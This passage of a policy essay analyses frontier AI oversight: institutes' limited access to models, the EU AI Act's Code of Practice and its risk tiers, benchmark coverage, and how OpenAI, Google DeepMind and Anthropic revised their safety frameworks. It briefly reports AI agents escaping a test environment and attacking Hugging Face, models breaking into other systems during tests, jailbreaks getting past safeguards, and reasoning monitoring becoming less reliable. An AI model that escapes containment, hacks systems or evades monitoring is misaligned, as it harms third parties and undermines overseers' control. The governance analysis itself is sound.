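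Developers also influence what institutes can learn by deciding which version of a model to hand over and for how long. The institutes had an early version of o1 for a limited period. It had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so staff had to adapt their own software to it. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests, and that users with more time would probably find ways to get more out of the model. A company can make an evaluation too optimistic without hiding anything, by delivering the model late or before it works properly.

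Developers can also withhold access. Martino Lena, citing The Next Web, writes that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Martino Lena allows that good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure could explain either decision. In any case, the UK institute could not require access. When Araujo and colleagues described it in 2024, it had no regulatory powers and depended on developers' willingness to cooperate.

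Government institutes also publish only some of their results. The UK institute tested both Claude and o1 in biology and published neither set of results. There is a security reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of where a model helps with pathogens could help someone cause harm, but readers cannot tell whether the results were reassuring. CAISI's reports on Chinese models can account for only a few of its 40-odd evaluations by May 2026. Its agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", which a company may prefer to discuss in private. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions a partnership with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating systems while keeping data confidential. This might ease some of the companies' worries about access, but not the public's worries about disclosure.

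CAISI can test Chinese models much more freely when their developers publish the weights. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without going through Z.ai. But the institutes reported on Kimi K3 before its weights were due out, and its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of hacking tests. An American institute can therefore examine and publicly criticise an open Chinese model more easily than an unreleased American one.

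Defenders of these terms usually argue that a body without regulatory powers can work closely with firms. A developer has less reason to hide a dangerous model from an institute that cannot fine it or block the release, and more reason to share a version with the safeguards off. Evaluators then learn things that a regulator who can only demand documents might miss. Araujo and colleagues call the relationship between the first institutes and industry "productively close", but report criticism that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. They also report a complaint that the institutes specialise too narrowly and may neglect fairness and bias, which developers also dropped when they moved from broad lists of harms to catastrophic risk.

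The defence is convincing about the tests themselves. Anthropic gave the institutes access to Claude, and they publicly reported that jailbreaks got past its safeguards, which a captured examiner would be unlikely to do. The defence is weaker on access, because close cooperation helps the public only while the firm wants to cooperate, and the firm is most likely to stop when a test might delay a valuable release. A legal right to see the model before release would solve this problem, and it need not include the power to decide whether the model is released.

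## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has legal powers over developers that the British and American institutes lack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to request a developer's technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. But the AI Act does not specify how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to sell, and the accompanying code of practice leaves that decision largely to the developer.

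Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. Developers of these models, which the EU calls providers, must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine providers for neglecting them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

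CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about what this means in practice. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way of complying. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers may comply with the Act by other means. CSET says signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. However, Article 55 of the Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for formal European standards. The Office can still ask whether a signatory is following the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google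 and Mistral AI supported the Code when it came out, while Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how thorough Meta's alternative measures would need to be.

### The four specified risks

Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks", regardless of which other risks it identifies. The definitions below paraphrase the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter.

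- CBRN: the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or making the weapons much more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
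- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The last definition, of manipulation, excludes much ordinary dishonesty. It might cover a model that helps a fraudster deceive a million pensioners, but not one that helps him deceive a single pensioner. The drafters kept manipulation on the list even though OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework that year.

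None of the four definitions contains a number. The Code refers to "significantly" lower barriers and "large-scale" attacks, whereas California's law sets thresholds in deaths and dollars. Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, the provider has to supply the numbers.

### How a provider sets its own limit

A signatory must write a safety framework much like the ones developers already had. Under Measure 4.1, the framework must explain how the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable.

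1. For each of the four specified risks, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or how likely harm is. For risks outside the four, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.
2. It makes the tiers measurable.
3. It includes at least one tier that the model has not reached. Otherwise, a provider whose model had passed every level would have no further level at which to act.
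4. It describes how it will use the tiers to judge each risk, and the overall risk, and justifies why this will keep the risks acceptable.
5. It applies the tiers with a safety margin.

If a risk is judged unacceptable, Measure 4.2 forbids the provider to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. California's law does not require this.

Suppose a provider defines a tier for cyber offence. A model reaches the tier if it can take over a simulated company network of 50 machines with working alarms, without human help, in at least five of ten attempts. The provider's newest model succeeds in two of ten. Once a model reaches the tier, the provider will let only vetted security firms use its hacking abilities. As a safety margin, the provider will impose this restriction at four successes. Until then, anyone can use the model, though a filter blocks openly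 criminal requests.

This invented tier satisfies the formal requirements because it describes a measurable capability that the model has not reached. The AI Office could still object to the details.

| What the provider decided | How the AI Office could object under the Code |
|---|---|
| A network of 50 machines with alarms | The likeliest victims, such as hospitals, have weaker defences, so the test does not represent the attack |
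| Ten attempts | The sample is too small for a reliable result |
| The instructions and tools given to the model | Real attackers would get more out of it, and the provider must match them |
| A margin of one success | The margin does not allow for the uncertainty of the test |
| A filter on criminal requests | Users can get around it with jailbreaks |
| Five successes as the limit | The provider has not justified why a lower rate is acceptable |

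The objection to the margin is the easiest to prove. If each attempt is independent, a model with a true success rate of 50% will succeed three or fewer times in about 17% of ten-attempt tests. In those cases, the provider would fail to detect that the model had reached the tier, despite the margin. With 100 attempts and a limit of 40 successes, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

The Office would find the limit itself much harder to challenge. The provider is already selling a model that takes over the network in one attempt out of five, and a criminal can keep trying. The provider might reply that real networks have human defenders, and that the same abilities help those defenders find weaknesses. The Office could answer that tiers must be "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. But it could not point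 to a figure in the Code that the provider had exceeded. The Office would have an easier case if the provider had written only "very dangerous hacking ability", because nobody can measure that.

Setting criteria in advance only partly prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance to suit a launch, although CSET argues that they can't do so. The provider in the example could raise the limit from five successes to eight by updating its framework. It would have to send the Office the unredacted new version within five business days, with a record of what it changed and why, but it would not need the Office's approval.

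The provider must also keep its framework "state-of-the-art", so the Office could object if the new tier were much laxer than its competitors' tiers. But this comparison would be less useful if all of them had lax tiers. The glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models, and the state of the art as going beyond that, at the forefront of research, governance and technology. This definition at least allows the Office to use evidence from outside the industry.

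### What the drafters took and what they added

The basic design, in which levels of capability trigger safeguards, comes from the developers' frameworks and METR's work on them. The rule about a tier not yet reached resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its next safety level before training a model that reached the current one. But the drafters did not copy the companies' most distinctive details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each chosen a different increase in computing power to determine when to run new tests, while the Code lets providers choose their own signals, including time, computing power or stages of development.

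The Code's safety margin has precedents too. Anthropic's 2023 policy left a buffer between its tests and its thresholds, and Google DeepMind planned "early warning" evaluations. The Code's margin has to cover more, because it must allow for a model that improves after the assessment, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that fail or are switched off.

The chapter goes further beyond the frameworks on outside evaluators. A provider must have independent experts test its model before release unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody qualified. The evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards, if appropriate, and enough time to test it. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. The provider needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse what they ask the model.

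After release, the provider must also give other independent evaluators free access, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These are better terms than the British and American institutes had when they tested OpenAI's o1. The provider chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office. The chapter gives no government institute the right to test a model before release.

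For the company's internal organisation, the drafters looked to other industries. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- a board committee or similar body oversees the company's risk management;
- the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and may not run research or products;
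- someone such as a head of internal audit checks the arrangements and gives the board assurance about them.

Companies can organise themselves differently, but the Code presumes that those following this model have complied. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October report by DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, links these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. Most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit, so these measures did not simply describe what developers already did.

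The drafters could also be exact when they had an outside source. Providers must protect their models from theft, and the Code describes the non-state attackers it has in mind. They are comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing equipment for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company. This description closely follows a category in RAND's report on securing model weights, which the Code cites elsewhere. The chapter has no comparable public standard for how capable a model must be before it needs this protection.

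The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A provider has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The developers' original frameworks set no such deadlines.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting, and they worked for nine months. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but the providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the providers privileged access.

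The workshops had a practical purpose, since only providers know how they test unreleased models. But they also let the companies discuss their objections directly with the people drafting the Code. The most disputed change to the list of risks happened during this process.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
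| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | On a list of further risks that providers might consider |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example that providers must draw on when they look for further risks |

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the Code should focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to other harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, objected when the third draft made it optional to assess discrimination.

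The final text is a compromise. Under Appendix 1.1, providers must look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power. This list is much broader than the developers' frameworks and closer to OpenAI's list of March 2023. However, each provider decides which of these risks its model poses, but cannot drop any of the four specified risks.

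The drafters also made some late changes in favour of fundamental rights. The Code has separate lists of model capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that might cause a systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces what appears to be an earlier version, with 13 capabilities and nine propensities. The final Code has 14 and ten. The new capability is causing "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The additional propensity comes from listing misalignment with human values separately, with disregard for fundamental rights as the example. The critics therefore seem to have won some changes, though only to the lists of possible causes.

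The chairs' closing statement contains a legal argument for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list, though it does not mention discrimination. They wrote that the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also be biased, so a provider can examine discrimination, conclude that it isn't specific to advanced models and go no further. The Code requires the link to advanced capabilities and treats a model's reach only as a contributing factor, so it would not be enough to argue that a more capable model is more dangerous in this respect because employers and banks will trust it with more decisions.

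The AI Act partly fills this gap with separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment and credit decisions, where discrimination is an obvious danger. But the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, so until then the Code's short list matters more than its drafters may have expected.

The final list differs in part from the industry's preferences too. The drafters also removed automated AI research from the compulsory risks, although Google DeepMind had given it its own category. They kept it as a possible cause of loss of control.

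### Which public tests cover these risks

Measuring a tier requires a test, but the Code does not prescribe any. It calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and gives examples of methods, including benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. If suitable public tests existed, the Office could compare providers without relying on tests the providers had designed.

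Prandi and colleagues looked for such tests among the benchmarks that developers commonly publish. They reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose five widely used benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Experts labeled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole set. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

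| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

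The researchers also grouped these counts under the Code's four risks. They counted 88.2% of the questions as covering harmful manipulation, 1.7% CBRN, 0.8% cyber offence and 0.4% loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because about 94% of it consists of questions on hallucination and bias. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Wrong answers to these counted as hallucinations, but they do not show that a model can manipulate people. The total may also count some questions more than once, because one question can test several things.

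The zeros should be read with similar caution, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as SecureBio, a biology test that their own review found at both OpenAI and Anthropic. General knowledge exams were also unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another server. The study shows that a provider could not satisfy the Code with the benchmark scores that usually accompany a new model. It doesn't prove that nobody has a test for loss of control, and the researchers acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from specialists.

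Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) later took the opposite approach in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, starting with safety benchmarks. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. They also rewrote the items and embedded them in simulated work settings, partly because models may have seen the originals in training. Public tests therefore exist for all four risks, though Emmerson and colleagues warn that coverage is uneven and that experts could reasonably disagree about which risk each benchmark belongs under.

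These tests would not be enough to set a tier. The Code requires tiers based on what a model can do, but the index's safety score mainly measures whether a model behaves harmfully when given the chance. A model may refuse a harmful request that it is able to carry out. Dashboard users can include ability in the score, but only through a general intelligence index that does not measure hacking or biology skills separately.

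The project also shows how much a model's score depends on the way its results are combined. Emmerson and colleagues gave each model an average score and another based on its worst response to each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower. A provider that reported averages could look considerably safer than one that reported worst cases, even if their models behaved identically.

Where no public test exists for a capability, the provider uses its own. The Code limits this freedom by requiring outside evaluators and by making the provider send the Office its results, its scoring methods and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The Office must still judge a test that it did not write, and it may have no test of its own for the same capability.

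### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) date the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely. Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office, and 29 August was a Saturday. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes her as saying the powers were first used "this week", which fits requests sent on Monday, 24 August.

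Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. The ten or so with the most advanced models received safety questions about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. About 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Each request must state a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

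The questions followed two events in July. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients of the questions, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She thought the industry's warnings about dangerous AI might be partly marketing, but said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not sell it.

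Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A request for information is an early step and may lead to no further action. The newsletter also reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

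The Office has had to find expertise quickly. In July 2025, the chairs warned that it had exceptional staff but too few of them, and that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments in AI. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

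### Does the AI Office control what it enforces?

In November 2026 Martino Lena argued that the Office is enforcing "definitions it has little power over". She objects that providers present value judgements as technical findings. For example, OpenAI reported that monitoring the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's own alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests could measure how much harder the monitoring had become, but someone would still have to judge how much loss of monitoring is acceptable.

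Her description fits some parts of the Code much better than others.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which risks must every provider assess? | The independent drafters, who fixed the four |
| Which further risks does a model pose? | The provider, using the Code's five broad types |
| What level of ability is too dangerous? | The provider, which must justify its answer |
| Which tests show that level? | The provider, within the Code's standards of quality |
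| Who tests the model from outside? | The provider, from qualified and independent evaluators |
| Does a government have a say in the release? | The provider, which only has to describe any such process |
| Has the provider broken the rules? | The AI Office, subject to the courts |

The argument is strongest on the level of danger, which is the most important item in the table. It is weaker on the names and definitions of the risks, because a provider can't redefine cyber offence or remove manipulation from the compulsory list. The Commission also seems willing to interpret the list broadly. When it announced the start of enforcement, it named the Code's four risks and added threats to fundamental rights. A press statement is weak evidence of how the Commission will treat actual cases, but this one suggests it has not simply accepted the industry's categories.

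The Office can also shape the definitions providers apply. Under the Code's recitals, the chapter is to be interpreted in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent companies guidance on conducting external evaluations along with its requests. So the Office had begun to influence the tests about two months before Martino Lena's article appeared. It could also influence the tiers, for instance by explaining what would make a limit on hacking ability inappropriate.

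Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish and maintain a taxonomy of the points at which providers have to make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. At each point, the provider would state its decision and the principle behind it. The Office could then compare companies and ask an outlier to explain its decision. She does not want regulators to set fixed safety standards, because the technology changes too quickly.

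Providers already have to give the Office some of this information. Their reports must explain how they scored each test and why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, and they must record their main decisions in case the Office asks for them. But there is no common format. If one provider sets its limit at five successful attacks in ten and another at one in 50, the two figures may appear in long documents with different headings, next to tests that nobody can compare. A taxonomy would put the figures side by side, making it much easier to challenge the first provider's choice as inappropriate.

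It would help outsiders less if the Office did not publish the answers. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this lack of transparency. The public may so never see the tier in the invented example, even though that tier determines who can use the model to attack a network.

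The taxonomy would also leave the provider's limit in place. A company could disclose that it accepts two successful attacks in ten, give a poor reason and keep selling the model until the Office was ready to argue that the limit breached the Code. To win that argument, the Office would need its own evidence about what such a model can do.

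## What happened when developers changed their own categories

Under the EU Code, a provider can rewrite its safety framework without the AI Office's approval. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all rewritten theirs since the spring of 2025. These rewrites allow a rough test of how independent the public rules are, because rules that merely follow the developers' frameworks should change when those frameworks do.

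### OpenAI drops persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, one of the original four.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion. This was the highest grade allowed for release, so OpenAI would have had to use safeguards to lower the score of any model graded higher before releasing it. OpenAI did not mention this. It removed the "low" and "medium" grades for every category, saying they had played no part in its practical work.

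OpenAI's stated reason was that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must now meet five criteria: there is a plausible path to severe harm, the capability can be measured, the threat of harm on that scale is realistic, the harm could not have been achieved with the tools of 2021, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which ones they failed. The last criterion would be hard for them to meet, since a propaganda campaign takes time and its opponents can answer it.

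OpenAI also argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from. It said it would address the rest through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and by investigating influence operations.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even a "research category", OpenAI's new label for dangers that it studies but does not yet track. He added that other developers' frameworks had never included it. Showing that persuasion could lead to thousands of deaths is probably a much bigger obstacle to tracking it than measuring its effects. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in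 experiments on influence.

OpenAI made three other changes to its categories at the same time. The table compares all four with the public rules that followed.

| OpenAI, April 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 | California's SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drops persuasion | Harmful manipulation is compulsory | Absent |
| Moves nuclear and radiological weapons to research categories | Compulsory, as part of CBRN | Covered, as part of CBRN |
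| Moves self-replication and long-range autonomy to research categories | Loss of control is compulsory, with self-replication as a possible cause | Covers models that evade control |
| Makes AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own | Automated AI research is only a possible cause of loss of control | Absent |

The Code's drafters did not adopt any of these changes by OpenAI. They had settled on their four compulsory risks in March, a month before OpenAI's revision, but they made other late changes and could have reconsidered the risks before July. OpenAI still endorsed the Code, which made manipulation a compulsory risk. If thezvi is right about the other frameworks, none of the three leading developers covered manipulation at the time.

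California's SB 53 is a weaker test of whether rules follow developers' changes. It leaves out persuasion, as OpenAI now does, but manipulation would rarely cause a single incident large enough for the law to cover, so California could have left it out regardless of OpenAI's decision. The law still covers nuclear weapons and models that evade control, which OpenAI had demoted.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

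On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" in version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches the new threshold if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind called the threshold exploratory.

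Google DeepMind's documents on the change do not attribute it to the Code, although the timing could suggest a link. Google had endorsed the Code in July, and the AI Act's duties had applied for seven weeks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the change builds on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. In a footnote, the framework credits the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum.

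A company representative told Axios about a new set of evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described one such design. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to no AI, a model that the researchers explicitly steer, or a model that they do not explicitly steer. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe what people do.

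Still, some of the wording suggests that the company had the Code in view:

- "Harmful manipulation" is the Code's own term, and had been since the March draft.
- Flynn and colleagues write about models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations. The Code defines loss of control with the same three verbs.
- Version 3.0 divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and "acceptance determination". METR (2025) uses much the same sequence in a template framework for developers, which it drew mainly from the Code.
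- Google DeepMind promised to check whether its framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", the AI Act's term.

Each of these could be a coincidence, but four in one revision strongly suggest that the Code influenced the document. However, Google DeepMind may have already planned to add a manipulation threshold and taken only its name and timing from the Code.

In version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind kept the threshold as exploratory and replaced "systemic risk" with "significant and severe risk". It also replaced its promise to update the framework at least once a year with a promise to review it that often. California law requires only a review, which may have given the company a reason to promise less.

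Google DeepMind and OpenAI have fairly similar views of the danger from manipulation. Google DeepMind argues that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so it does not recommend expensive security for models that reach the threshold. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable rests on similar reasoning. But Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list while OpenAI removed it, which makes it harder to say that the EU adopted an industry view.

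### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a different kind of change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its scaling policy dropped its 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes more critically that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

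OpenAI had written a competitor clause into its own framework ten months earlier. The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then say publicly that it has relaxed them, and keep them more protective than the competitor's.

How much of this affected Anthropic's legal duties depends on the jurisdiction.

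| Jurisdiction | Legal position in February 2026 | Effect of dropping the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Code forbids a signatory to proceed while it judges a risk unacceptable; fines were not yet possible | None on the duty |
| California | A large developer must follow its published framework, but need not promise to pause | None, unless the pledge was in the framework that Anthropic published for the law |
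| New York | The RAISE Act was not yet in force | None |
| Illinois | No law yet | None |

So the EU duty still applies even though the pledge is gone. In practice it is less strict than it looks, because Anthropic defines its own risk tiers and could argue that a model adds little risk when a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that justification is adequate. It may also have to wait before it can enforce the duty, since enforcement begins in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance for AI Companies*.

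Anthropic's pledge to pause was probably never enforceable in California. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself a "voluntary framework". In its announcement of version 3.0, which MarketNews reproduced, Anthropic wrote that the company meets the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code through other documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Even if the Frontier Compliance Framework contained a promise to pause, Anthropic could have removed that promise by publishing the change and a reason.

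In the same announcement, Anthropic took some credit for those laws, saying that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own had helped inform them. But California made the framework a legal duty and left out the promise to stop. Anthropic's reason for abandoning that promise is a fairly good argument for putting it into law. If one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals carry on, a rule that binds all of them would achieve more than a pledge.

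Anthropic has revised the policy more often since rewriting it in February 2026. It issued three new versions between September 2023 and the rewrite, and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four more by 8 July. To keep its rules in line with the policy over those later months, a legislature would have had to amend them about once a month.

### Frameworks written for regulators

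OpenAI also publishes a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is both OpenAI's legally required framework in California and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI assembled it from the regulators' texts and its own.

| Part of the framework | Closest earlier wording |
|---|---|
| Definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risk | The EU Code, almost word for word |
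| Definition of loss of control | The EU Code, plus SB 53's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Definition of harmful manipulation | The EU Code's opening, without its reference to beliefs |
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53, which also counts serious injuries |
| Upper two tiers for CBRN and for cyber offence | OpenAI's own "high" and "critical" thresholds of April 2025 |
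| Tiers for loss of control | Mostly new, and exploratory except on self-improvement |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | None |

Here the regulator influences the developer, at least on the categories. OpenAI's definition of cyber offence includes "vulnerability discovery" and "operational use". Both phrases come from the 2023 White House commitments and now apply to OpenAI again as part of its legal obligations.

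The thresholds came from OpenAI, not the regulators. Where OpenAI already had a definition of "high" or "critical" for a danger, it renamed the level tier 2 or tier 3 and changed little else. In biology, for example, a model reaches tier 2 when it gives meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. This was OpenAI's "high" threshold in April 2025.

OpenAI's public commitments cover persuasion again, now under the European term "manipulation", but its position has hardly changed. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release is likely to work better than testing a model beforehand. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but does not yet do so for manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI's full framework, which goes to the AI Office, may contain tiers for manipulation that the public summary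 omits.

In the manipulation passage, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" is "subject to further research" and "may be substantially changed over time", although there is no tier on the page. Google DeepMind had used the last two phrases about its own manipulation threshold in September 2025, before SB 53 became law and gave OpenAI a reason to write the document. OpenAI seems to have borrowed the caveat from Google DeepMind without the threshold it described.

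OpenAI did make the definition more concrete. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) had criticised the Code's language on manipulation as too abstract and asked for it to name specific threats, such as faked messages that discourage people from voting. OpenAI's definition mentions election interference and influence operations. But without a tier, neither example commits OpenAI to act at a particular level of ability.

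On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI presented all this as continuity. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes how the company has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". It also says that OpenAI contributed to the Code, and that the Code builds on work OpenAI had advanced. Both claims can be true. A company that helped write a rule will find it easier to comply with, and a company publishing its account just before enforcement begins has good reason to stress how little it needed to change.

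Google has kept a single framework. Staff at GovAI, a research organisation, tentatively welcome this in their newsletter frontierrisk (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). They doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI needed separate documents for compliance. Separate documents do benefit the public, because a company can then experiment with stricter promises without risking a fine each time it breaks one.

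### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face attack

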